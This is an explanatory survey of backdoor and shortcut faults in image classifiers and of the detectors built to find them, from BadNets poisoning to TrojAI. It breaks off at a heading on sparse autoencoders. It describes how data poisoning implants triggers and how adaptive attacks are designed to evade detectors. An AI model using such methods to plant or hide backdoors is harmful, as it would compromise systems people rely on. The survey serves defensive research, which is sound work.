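# Detecting hidden triggers and backdoors in vision models through learned feature dictionaries

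## Backdoors and shortcuts in image classifiers

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "landbird". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled images rather than follow written rules, so nobody can look up what a given network responds to. A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone has implanted in the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. Usually the network gives any picture containing the trigger one label chosen by the attacker, the *target class*. A *shortcut* arises without an attacker, when the network relies on something that happened to accompany the label in the training data, such as the water behind a duck. A network with either fault can still score well on an ordinary test, so researchers also examine the network's internal activity.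 One tool for this is the feature dictionary, a learned set of directions that splits the activity into many separate features.

### What a classifier computes

To the network an image is a long list of numbers. A series of layers transforms that list step by step. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer before by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function:

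$$a_i = \phi(w_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

The vector $a_i$ is the *activation* at layer $i$. The last layer produces one score per class, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable class. Training adjusts the weights until its predictions match the labels of the training images. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters across the image. This design is older but still common in this research, and ResNet18 and ResNet50 both use it.

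*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which instead cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into square patches with sides of $P$ pixels. This gives $HW/P^2$ patches, or 196 for a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector, or *token*, and the network adds a code for the patch's position. The network also has a CLS token (short for "class"), which does not come from a patch, and it computes the final scores from this token's last state alone. In the base-size model, every token is a vector of 768 numbers that passes through 12 layers.

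Each of those layers has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP then processes each token separately. Each part adds its result to the token's existing vector. Interpretability researchers call this running total the *residual stream*. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared space in which a token's state is a combination of many feature directions, possibly more than the space has dimensions. A sticker in the corner of a picture first affects only the tokens for that corner, so it can change the label only if attention carries information about it to the CLS token.

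### How poisoned data implants a backdoor

The standard attack comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training images (the *poisoning rate*) and changes their labels to the target class. Only the trigger explains those labels, so the network learns it during ordinary training, along with everything else.

Gu and his colleagues trained a backdoor into a detector for American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The detector misclassified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained without the backdoor. When they put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor persisted in weaker form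 after partial retraining on Swedish signs, with accuracy falling from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on marked ones.

The usual measure of such an attack is the *attack success rate*, which Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $T$ adds the trigger, and $y$ is the true label. The condition excludes images in the target class, since a sound classifier would give them that label anyway.

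The recipe has an obvious weakness, because a picture of a truck labelled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Researchers call this *dirty-label* poisoning. In *clean-label* poisoning, every altered image keeps a label that a person would accept, but the attack is harder to carry out. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger only on images that truly belonged to the target class, the attack mostly failed: even with 25% of the images poisoned, the success rate passed 50% for only one class. The network could recognise these images from their content, so relying on the trigger helped little in training. They fixed this by distorting the images slightly to make the content harder to learn from, which left the trigger as the easier cue. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that clean-label attacks generally need a higher poisoning rate and achieve a lower success rate, although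 newer attacks do better in some cases.

### Types of trigger

A trigger doesn't have to be a sticker. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) compares many attacks on one network, ResNet18, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The figures below are for a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Trigger | What it does to the image | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate |
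|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | Nothing | 94.7% | – |
| Patch | Covers one small area with a fixed pattern | 94.5% | 100% |
| Blended pattern | Mixes a faint picture or noise into the whole image | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Warp | Bends the whole image slightly, always in the same way | 93.4% | 98.5% |
| Style | Gives the whole image a set look, such as sunrise light | 95.0% | 100% |

Triggers vary in how visible they are. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), an early study of blended triggers, mixed a pattern of glasses into training images so faintly that people hardly noticed it, then used a stronger version during the attack. The warp is even harder to notice. When Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, asked people to tell altered images from clean ones, they misjudged 28% of the images with the warp and at most 8% with any of the four older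 triggers tested. However, subtle triggers do not always work. On a small vision transformer, Tajalli and colleagues got only 22% attack success with the warp, compared with 100% with the patch.

A natural object can also be a trigger, which means the attacker does not have to edit any pixels. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) relabelled about one in 1,500 images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, because they contained an object such as a fork. The network then tended to label photographs with forks in them as cicadas. The four backdoors of this type worked on only 31% to 43% of images, much less reliably than patches, but they are probably the closest to the mistakes that networks learn without an attacker.

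A clean test set misses all of these backdoors because it measures accuracy on images without the trigger, which the attacker leaves nearly unchanged. The largest loss in the table is 1.3 points, and the network with the style backdoor scores slightly above the clean one. Natural-object triggers are a partial exception, since a test set may include a few forks. But a few extra errors among thousands of images hardly change the average, and nobody would know to check the forks. Casper et al. put 12 backdoors of various types into one network, and its clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. A buyer would need a clean version of the same network to notice that drop.

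### Shortcuts, Waterbirds and CelebA

A *spurious correlation* is a link in the data between a label and something that does not define the class. For example, if most cows in the images stand on grass and most camels on sand, a network can classify many of the images correctly from the ground alone. A network that relies on such a link has a *shortcut*.

The usual test case is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, so the background alone gives the right answer 19 times out of 20. Bird and background together make four groups:

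| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

The counts come from *Mind the GAP* (2024). In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because 56 images or fewer would be too few for a reliable estimate. The standard measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the network's accuracy on the group where it does worst. With ordinary training, Sagawa and her co-authors got 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. The network had classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%.

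Their average slightly overstates the network's accuracy because it weights each group by its share of the skewed training set. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) counts every test image equally and reports an accuracy of 93.6% overall and 74.9% on the worst group. Without the 240 training images that break the pattern, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% on the worst group, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Qwen3-VL, a large general-purpose vision-language model, also does worse on the worst group, with 86.5% overall and 70.6% on that group even when instructed to ignore the background.

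CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, contains a correlation between hair colour and gender that nobody constructed. The task is to recognise blond hair, and over 94% of the blond people in the training set are women, according to *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025). Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. This dataset is harder to work with because researchers cannot create more images of blond men by pasting pictures together, and the test set has just 180 of them.

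### What backdoors and shortcuts have in common

With both backdoors and shortcuts, a feature of the image influences the network's label in a way it should not. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger is itself a feature of the data, and that no method can tell it from other features without assumptions about natural images or the attack. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels, and the resulting network leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared. Such a dataset could be the result of an attack, or it could just happen to contain many cats in hats. They also found that a network trained on unaltered data can label a picture "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is pasted into it.

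In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 normally trained models from the internet, most of them image classifiers, and found 315 "natural backdoors", with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Tao et al. attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the datasets. An auditor therefore can't treat a working trigger as proof that someone planted it.

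Backdoors, however, are planted deliberately, and an attacker can choose a trigger that no ordinary user would ever submit. A shortcut arises by accident from a cue that is common in ordinary data, such as the background of a bird picture. An auditor who suspects the background can sort the available images by it and compare accuracy between the groups, but sorting clean images can't reveal a trigger patch that none of them contains. Planted triggers also tend to be stronger, with success rates near 100%, while the Waterbirds network of Sagawa et al. still classified 60% of its worst group correctly. The fork and similar cues, at 31% to 43%, are more like shortcuts in strength.

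### What an auditor has and what an auditor must do

How hard an audit is depends heavily on what the auditor has to work with. Four levels of access cover most of the research:

- The auditor has triggered examples in hand. Karayalçin and colleagues work this way and compare a network's activations on the same images with and without the trigger. They call this knowledge unrealistic for a defender, and use it to study how backdoors work.
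- The auditor has the training data, which may be poisoned, but does not know which images to distrust. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank 50,000 others, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly their labels fitted. The 300 most suspicious included about 20 of the poisoned ones. Clean-label poisoning takes away the very clue that this check needs.
- The auditor has a clean reference model, ideally one of the same design with trusted training data. Differences between the two networks then become evidence, though some differences arise between any two training runs.
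- The auditor has only the suspect model and some clean images. This is the position of anyone who downloads a finished network from a stranger.

These levels of access can overlap. One measure that Tajalli and colleagues propose needs both the trigger and a reference model. A method that succeeds with triggered examples may not help someone who has only clean images, so readers need to consider what access a method requires when they judge its reported success.

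Audits also differ in their goal. *Flagging* a model means deciding whether it has a backdoor. *Naming the target class* means finding the label the attacker wanted. *Identifying the trigger* means describing the pattern, style or object well enough for a person to recognise it. *Removing the behaviour* means changing the network to disable the trigger while maintaining clean accuracy.

Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at another. Some defences try to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. Fine-Pruning, as Nguyen and Tran describe it, removes neurons that stay dormant on clean images, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. Removing a shortcut, by contrast, often starts from a known cause. Roder and Schweighofer knew beforehand that the background was the problem in Waterbirds, so they trained a network on images with randomly swapped backgrounds.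 This raised worst-group accuracy from 33% to about 92%, even though no original training image broke the usual pairing of bird and background.

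## Established backdoor detectors and what each assumes

An auditor rarely has an image with the trigger in it, so backdoor detectors rely on an assumption about triggers, for example that they are small, or that images containing them produce unusual activations. A detector can work well while its assumption holds, but attackers know the published detectors and have designed many newer triggers to violate one of these assumptions.

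### Trigger inversion

*Trigger inversion* tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input change that forces a given label. The best-known method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. Its search follows gradients, so it needs the network's weights. It also needs an *audit set*, the images an auditor has for examining a model, but a small set of correctly labelled clean images is enough.

Neural Cleanse represents a trigger by a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $p$, which supplies the new colours. For each class $c$ in turn, it solves

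$$\min_{m,p}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot p),\, c\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here $x$ runs over the audit set and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the network gives class $c$ a high probability. The term $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts. A large enough change can force any label; for example, pasting a whole bird over a truck can produce the label "bird". If someone has planted a trigger for "bird", however, a much smaller change is enough. The auditor therefore compares the final mask sizes across classes and looks for a class whose mask is unusually small.

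Suppose a network with ten classes gives mask sizes of 96, 102, 88, 110, 95, 105, 99, 91, 100 and 22. The median is 97.5. The *median absolute deviation* is the median of the ten distances from that value, here 5.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The last class then gets an *anomaly index* of

$$\frac{|22 - 97.5|}{1.4826 \times 5.5} \approx 9.3$$

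The threshold is 2, so the method flags the network and names the last class as the target. The next-smallest mask, 88, scores only 1.2. The method uses medians because an outlier barely affects them. With the ordinary mean (90.8) and standard deviation (23.7), the same class would score only 2.9, because its small mask inflates the standard deviation.

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie et al., 2025) explains the threshold as a 95% interval, assuming that the mask sizes of untargeted classes follow a normal distribution. Even if they do, about 2.3% of these classes will fall below the lower limit by chance. A clean network with ten classes would then raise a false alarm about one time in five, and one with 43 classes would do so more than half the time. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, the test cannot work because both masks are equally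 far from the median, so each scores 0.67 whatever its size.

The search is also slow for networks with many classes, because it runs once per class. Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, timed Neural Cleanse at 44 seconds for a network with 10 classes and 557 seconds for one with 43. K-Arm, a later method, devotes more of the search to classes whose masks are small or shrinking fast. This cuts the time by 62% to 99% compared with older methods, according to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*.

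TABOR, also from 2019, keeps the search and the outlier test but changes what counts as a plausible trigger. It adds four terms to the objective that penalise reconstructions that are large or scattered or that hide important parts of the picture. It then ranks the classes by a measure of trigger quality instead of mask size alone. These changes are meant to reduce false alarms, but they add more settings to tune and narrow the assumption about the trigger, which Jia and colleagues summarise as a geometric shape or symbol in the corner of the image. Casper and colleagues later tested whether people could recognise triggers from TABOR's reconstructions.

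A reconstructed mask often looks like coloured noise, so an auditor cannot tell from it what object to watch for. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) add a second step for face recognition in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*. They collect pictures of sunglasses, hats, false moustaches and similar accessories, find the position and scale where each one best matches the raw reconstruction, and paste it there on clean faces. The accessory that most often forces the target label is the suspected trigger. The top five candidates included an object of the right type and colour for 74% of the 50 backdoored networks, compared with 56% for a brute-force search that pasted every object at many positions.

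Deciding whether a network had a backdoor was harder. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, Raj and colleagues report a true positive rate of 0.94 and a false positive rate of 0.5. At those rates, if one network in a hundred had a backdoor, fewer than two in a hundred alarms would come from backdoored networks. Raj and colleagues suggest that the false alarms point to real weaknesses that nobody planted, much like the natural backdoors Tao and colleagues found in ordinary models.

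### Inverting styles and warps

A small mask cannot reproduce a trigger that warps the whole image or gives it a sunrise tint. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022), Wang, Mei and colleagues moved part of the search from the pixels to the network's activations. They found that, in ResNet18 networks with six kinds of backdoor, triggered images had nearly the same values on a small set of neurons, whatever else the images showed. These activations therefore lie close to a hyperplane.

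Their method, FeatureRE, cuts the network at its last convolutional layer into a part $A$, which turns an image into activations, and a part $B$, which turns activations into class scores. It then looks for an image transformation $F$, itself a neural network, and a mask $m$ over the activations:

$$\min_{F,m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot t),\, c\big), \qquad t = \operatorname{mean}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)$$

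Here $a$ is the activations of clean images, and $t$ is the masked neurons' average activations on transformed images. The search keeps $F(x)$ close to the original image, makes transformed images produce similar activations on the masked neurons, and limits the mask's size. FeatureRE flags the network if writing $t$ into the masked neurons makes it classify more than 80% of clean images as class $c$. It repeats the search for pairs of source and target classes, because some triggers work only on images from one class.

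One test used 20 small networks for handwritten digits, ten of them with a warp backdoor. TABOR caught three of the ten and raised two false alarms, while FeatureRE caught nine and raised one. Wang and colleagues report an average detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE across all datasets and attacks. They also disabled the backdoor by flipping the sign of the masked activations, which cut the attack success rate to 0.26% with almost no loss of clean accuracy. All the networks were convolutional, and the tests predate several attacks used in current papers.

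An attacker who controls training can also make the trigger harder to find. Jia et al. report that lowering the learning rate on the backdoored data is enough to evade Neural Cleanse. Reese et al. describe another attack, GRASP, which changes how sharply the network's output varies around triggered images so that a gradient-based search no longer finds the trigger.

### Activations of the training data

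An auditor who has the training data can look for the poisoned images directly. Suppose an attacker has added a patch to some pictures of trucks and labelled them "bird". The network gives them the same label as real birds, but it does so because of the patch, and this difference may show in the activations.

*Activation clustering* (2018) records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image with a given label, reduces them to a few dimensions and splits them into two clusters. If the clusters are clearly distinct, the smaller one may contain the poisoned images, and the class is probably the target. The algorithm also splits clean classes in two, so interpreting the clusters takes some judgement. In a clean class of bird images, for example, birds in flight and birds on branches might form equally distinct clusters.

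*Spectral signatures*, another method from 2018, gives each image a score. Within each class, it subtracts the mean activation $\bar a$, finds the direction $v$ along which the activations vary most, and computes

$$s_i = \big((a(x_i) - \bar a)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The auditor removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. This works if the poisoned images are different enough from the rest, and numerous enough, to determine the main direction of variation. At a poisoning rate of 0.3% on CIFAR-10, 150 poisoned images join a class of 5,000 bird images, so ordinary differences between birds can easily determine that direction instead.

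Both methods assume that triggered images produce different activations in the network than clean images do. The Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend attacks are designed to remove that difference. The attacker leaves the original label on some triggered images, which weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. In Adaptive Blend, the attacker also hides random parts of the trigger during training.

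Tajalli and colleagues measured the effect with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when triggered and clean activations form separate groups and near 0 when they overlap. With 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, an ordinary patch scored 0.36 with a 100% attack success rate, while Adaptive Patch scored 0.05 with a 92% success rate. Adaptive Patch is unreliable, though, and succeeded only 3% of the time on CIFAR-100 at the same poisoning rate. On CIFAR-10, a different measure of the distance between the two groups was only a quarter lower for Adaptive Patch than for the ordinary patch, so a better detector might still have found the poisoned images.

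Someone who has only the finished network can't use activation clustering or spectral signatures. A client who pays a cloud provider to train a network can't rely on them either, because a dishonest provider can add poisoned images without revealing them.

### Checks on incoming images

Other detectors wait until the network is in use and examine each image as it arrives. STRIP blends the incoming image with several clean ones and looks at the resulting predictions. A photograph of a truck blended with a dog, a ship and a frog should give varied and uncertain answers. If the network says "bird" every time, something in the incoming image is overriding the rest. STRIP measures this with the entropy of the predicted probabilities,

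$$H = -\sum_c q_c \log q_c$$

where $q_c$ is the probability of class $c$, and it rejects the image if the average entropy is too low. It therefore needs class probabilities and some clean images, but no access to the weights. Wang and colleagues note that it fails when the trigger lies near the centre of the image or overlaps the main object, which includes warps and styles. Blending then damages the trigger along with everything else.

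TRIM, a newer method described in *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), needs only the network's predicted label. It uses a general segmentation model to divide the image into regions, then paints over one region at a time with plausible background and classifies the image again. If the label changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It then paints over all the marked regions together and classifies the cleaned image. TRIM reduced attack success to 1.16% in the best case, and its highest clean accuracy was 87.87%.

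Painting over the truck in a picture of a truck also changes the label, so TRIM skips large regions, which are likely to show the main object. This means it can miss a large trigger. It can also miss triggers when an image contains two, because removing the weaker one leaves the label unchanged.

Checks of this kind can detect a backdoor only after an attacker has submitted a triggered image, so they do not show whether a model is safe to deploy. They also slow down every prediction. However, they give the auditor an example of the trigger to examine, which methods that work from clean images do not provide.

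### Explanation heatmaps

NeuronInspect (Huang et al.) searches heatmaps of clean images for traces of the trigger. For each class, it computes the gradient of the pre-softmax score with respect to each pixel and keeps only the positive values. A class's heatmap should vary with the image in a clean network, but in a backdoored network the target class's heatmap may show the same small spot every time, because the network is sensitive to the trigger's location even when the trigger is absent.

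The method turns this idea into one number per class:

$$s_c = \lambda_1 \lVert M\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla^2 M\rVert_1 + \lambda_3 \lVert B(M_1)\oplus \dots \oplus B(M_k)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the total brightness of the heatmap $M$, and the middle term is large when bright pixels are scattered. In the last term, $B$ turns each of $k$ heatmaps into black and white, and $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, so for two images the term counts the pixels where their black-and-white heatmaps differ. A target class should have a small value on all three terms. The method then flags target classes with the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, again with a threshold of 2.

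On networks for handwritten digits, the anomaly index was 3.64 for a single-pixel trigger and between 6.05 and 6.67 for larger triggers of up to four by four pixels. The clean network scored 1.77, fairly close to the threshold. NeuronInspect took less than a tenth as long as Neural Cleanse because it needs only a few gradients per class instead of a full optimisation.

Those results date from 2019, and digits on an empty background are an easy case. The method identifies the target class but does not reconstruct the trigger, so an auditor has little with which to verify an alarm. It also assumes that the trigger is in one place. A warp leaves no single spot for the heatmap to highlight, and Jia and colleagues list it among the newer attacks that can defeat detectors of this generation.

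### Detectors trained on other networks

One can train many networks with and without backdoors and let a second classifier learn the difference, without deciding in advance what a backdoor should look like. The largest test of this idea was TrojAI, a programme of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) that started in 2020. The report by Reese and colleagues is the programme's final account. In each round, the organisers trained a collection of clean and backdoored networks and released some of them with labels. Research teams built detectors and submitted them to a server, which ran them on other networks that the teams never saw.

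The teams mainly used trigger inversion or *weight analysis*. Weight analysis does not run the network on any image. A typical version computes statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the largest value, norms and the eigenvalues of the weight matrices, and trains a standard classifier on them. Another version puts all the weights into one vector and fits a linear classifier. The team using this version sorted the weights first, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and equivalent networks can therefore have quite different vectors.

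Weight analysis is fast and did best on small networks and where many labelled examples were available. It is much easier when all the networks started from one known source model, because the detector can subtract the source and examine only what changed. Large networks doing simple tasks were difficult. According to Reese et al., their spare capacity lets a backdoor spread out, so its effect on any one statistic is small.

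The programme's main measure was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored network a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best trigger-inversion detectors scored 0.91 to 0.93 in the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, and 0.86 in September 2022. Scores depended heavily on the details of the method. In the February 2021 round, one team's trigger inversion scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61.

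These scores apply to networks made in the same way as the labelled examples. When the organisers tested detectors from three rounds on networks from the other two, the results were usually much worse. One team's detectors for the December 2020 round did well on that round's networks and sometimes on the previous round's, but none worked well on the next round's. The same team's later detectors transferred better, so designing for variety helps. A separate analysis found that many detectors were fairly robust to a change of architecture or source dataset but extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. An auditor rarely knows these details for a downloaded model.

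Throughout the programme, detectors also falsely flagged some clean networks because these had learned spurious correlations that behave like triggers. Reese and colleagues conclude that reliably distinguishing these "natural trojans" from planted ones remains a research problem.

Jia and colleagues designed a method for clients who pay someone else to train a network. The client divides training into short runs and sends some of them to several cloud providers at once. Honest providers should return similar networks, while a provider that is also teaching a backdoor should return a different one. In a test where half the providers were malicious, the method identified 99.6% of them. It needs no assumption about the trigger, but it requires that some providers are honest and that the malicious ones don't work together, and it can't check a network that has already been trained.

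### Newer attacks and vision transformers

Detectors are hard to compare across papers because the papers use different attacks, datasets and measures. BackdoorBench, a widely used public benchmark, runs attacks and defences in one code base. However, its main scores are clean accuracy and attack success rate after the defence has finished, so they mostly measure how well a defence removes a backdoor rather than how well it detects one.

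In the most recent of these comparisons, Tajalli and colleagues tested ten defences, including Neural Cleanse, TABOR, spectral signatures, STRIP and FeatureRE, against ten attacks. They also measured how much each attack changes the image, how well its activations separate from clean ones, and how strongly the backdoor is concentrated in a few parts of the network. Each defence tended to do best against attacks that leave the kind of trace it is designed to detect, and none was reliable against all ten. No attack left the smallest trace on all three measures. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly more concentrated traces in the network (rank correlation −0.28). An auditor is therefore better off using several detectors of different types than only the best-scoring one. TrojAI's organisers reached a similar conclusion when they combined detectors from different teams.

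Most of these methods were developed on convolutional networks, and there are signs that they work less well on vision transformers. The patch trigger had a silhouette score of 0.51 on ResNet18 but only 0.26 on a small vision transformer, although the attack works equally well on both. Activation clustering would therefore have a weaker separation to detect on the transformer. Other triggers changed less; the blended pattern's score fell from 0.47 to 0.43. When attacks were ranked by how well their activations separate, the rankings were similar on two convolutional networks (a Kendall correlation of 0.73) but much less similar on ResNet18 and the transformer (0.35). The usual measures of concentration in the weights can't be computed on transformers, because they refer to convolutional channels. Karayalçin and colleagues propose a weight scan made for vision transformers.

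The TrojAI results loosely fit this picture. The September 2022 round had the lowest top score of the rounds and included vision transformers as well as ResNets. But it also used different images and up to 120 classes, so the architecture may not be the reason. Some attacks also fail on transformers. One that reduces the number of colours in the image succeeded 99.8% of the time on ResNet18 but only 3.5% on the small transformer, so a detector that finds nothing in that transformer has missed little. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the architecture, and the small transformer reached only 81% clean accuracy, compared with the ResNet's 95%. A drop in detector performance on transformers is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

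Checks on incoming images should be affected least, because they don't look inside the network. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests one on the vision transformer in CLIP, a model that places images and captions in a shared vector space. A backdoor in CLIP moves a triggered image's vector towards that of the attacker's caption, so an ordinary detector may have no classifier scores to examine. The method covers one square of the image at a time and measures how far the image's vector moves, then examines the most sensitive areas more closely and paints over suspicious regions. It reduced attack success to 1.05% in the best case, with clean accuracy of up to 86.34%.

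### Can a detector do without assumptions?

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a detector cannot distinguish a backdoor attack from a natural feature using the training set alone. In their example, pictures of cats in hats could come from an attack or from a quirk of the collection, with exactly the same images and labels. A detector that sees only the training set must give the same result in both cases, so it either misses the attack or flags a clean dataset. More computing power or a better statistic would not help, because the two cases differ only in how the data came about.

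Every detector described so far assumes something about triggers or about natural images. Neural Cleanse assumes that natural features need large masks. Activation clustering assumes that images of ordinary birds don't form two separate groups. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the network's output on other examples that have it. A few pictures with a patch are enough to teach the network that the patch means "bird", whereas one more picture of a beak makes little difference.

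One detection method assumes that poisoned images support one another's predictions unusually strongly. It trains many networks on random subsets of the data to estimate how much each training image affects the prediction for every other, then searches for a group with high mutual influence and removes it. If the assumption holds, the method provably finds the poisoned images. It requires the training data and a large number of training runs.

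The assumption that the planted feature is the strongest seems reasonable for a patch with 100% success, but it is weaker for the attacks that matter most to a careful defender. Adaptive Patch and Adaptive Blend are designed to weaken the link between trigger and label, and the fork trigger of Casper and colleagues worked on under half of the images. A natural feature might also be stronger than the planted one, such as a photographer's watermark that appears on most pictures of one class. The method would then remove the watermarked pictures and leave the backdoor in place.

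Ex-Ray, a filter from the TrojAI programme, narrows the problem without solving it in general. After trigger inversion, it tries to separate natural triggers from planted ones. It takes clean images from two classes and finds the smallest set of neurons whose activations, when swapped between the classes, also swap the labels. If a reconstructed trigger acts through mostly the same neurons, Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Reese and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. But Ex-Ray introduces its own assumption that a planted trigger won't resemble the target class, and an attacker could choose one that does.

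More information about the model's history also helps. The argument of Khaddaj and colleagues applies to a detector that has only the data, whereas the client in Jia and colleagues' scheme knows what the data and training procedure should have been. In other cases, the auditor may not need to know where a trigger came from. A small patch that makes a network classify every picture as a tennis ball is a fault that an attacker can exploit, whether or not anyone planted it. The trigger's origin matters when deciding whether to trust the supplier, but the decision to deploy the network depends mainly on what the trigger can do.

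Theorists have proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector can find certain specially built backdoors. For the ordinary backdoors that most experiments use, whether a detector succeeds depends on the access and assumptions below.

| Method | Access needed | Assumption made | Task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and a small clean audit set | The trigger is small, and few classes are targets | Flags the model, names the target class, reconstructs a trigger |
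| TABOR | Weights and a small clean audit set | The trigger is a compact shape away from the main object | The same, with fewer false alarms intended |
| FeatureRE | Weights and clean images of every class | Triggered images share values on a few neurons | The same, including warps and styles; can also disable the backdoor |
| Object search for face recognition | Weights, clean faces and pictures of candidate objects | The trigger resembles one of the candidates | Flags the model, names the target class, identifies the object |
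| Activation clustering | Training data and a network trained on it | Poisoned images form their own cluster within a class | Names the target class and the suspect images |
| Spectral signatures | Training data and a network trained on it | Poisoned images determine the main direction of variation | Lists suspect images for removal |
| STRIP | Class probabilities, clean images and incoming images | The trigger still works after blending | Flags individual images |
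| TRIM | Predicted labels and incoming images | The trigger lies in regions of limited size | Flags and cleans individual images |
| NeuronInspect | Weights and clean images | The target class has a compact heatmap that stays the same across images | Flags the model and names the target class |
| Weight analysis in TrojAI | Weights and labelled clean and backdoored networks | The suspect network resembles the labelled ones | Flags the model |
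| Replicated training | Control of the training job and several providers | Some providers are honest, and malicious ones don't cooperate | Identifies dishonest providers during training |
| Strongest-feature search | Training data and many training runs | The trigger is the strongest feature in the data | Lists suspect images for removal |

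## How a feature dictionary is learned from a vision model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures compare whole activation vectors. A feature dictionary instead represents each vector as a sum of learned directions, so an auditor can check the directions one at a time for any that should not affect the label. Researchers developed this approach because single neurons are often hard to interpret, although there is now disagreement about how hard they are to interpret.

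### Why one neuron can respond to several things

A *neuron* is a unit that contributes one number to a layer's activations. One way to interpret a neuron is to collect the images that give it a high value, but often these images have nothing in common. For example, one neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023). Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions overlap.

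Take a layer with two neurons. Suppose fur has the direction (1, 0) and wheels have the direction (0.6, 0.8). An image with fur at strength 2 and wheels at strength 1 gives the activation

$$2\,(1,\,0) + 1\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (2.6,\,0.8)$$

The first neuron's value of 2.6 is the sum of 2 from the fur and 0.6 from the wheels. Anyone who knows the two feature directions can separate these contributions. Only wheels affect the second neuron, so their strength is 0.8/0.8 = 1. Subtracting their contribution from the first neuron's value gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 for the fur.

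In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance, so an algorithm has to learn them from many activations. It relies on *sparsity*, the assumption that each image contains only a few of the possible features. Images with wheels but no fur lie along (0.6, 0.8), which makes that direction visible in the data. Sparsity also helps to choose between dictionaries. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuild the same activation exactly, but their strengths of 2.6 and 0.8 add up to 3.4, while those of the correct pair add up to 3. An algorithm that penalizes large totals therefore selects the correct pair.

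### Sparse autoencoders

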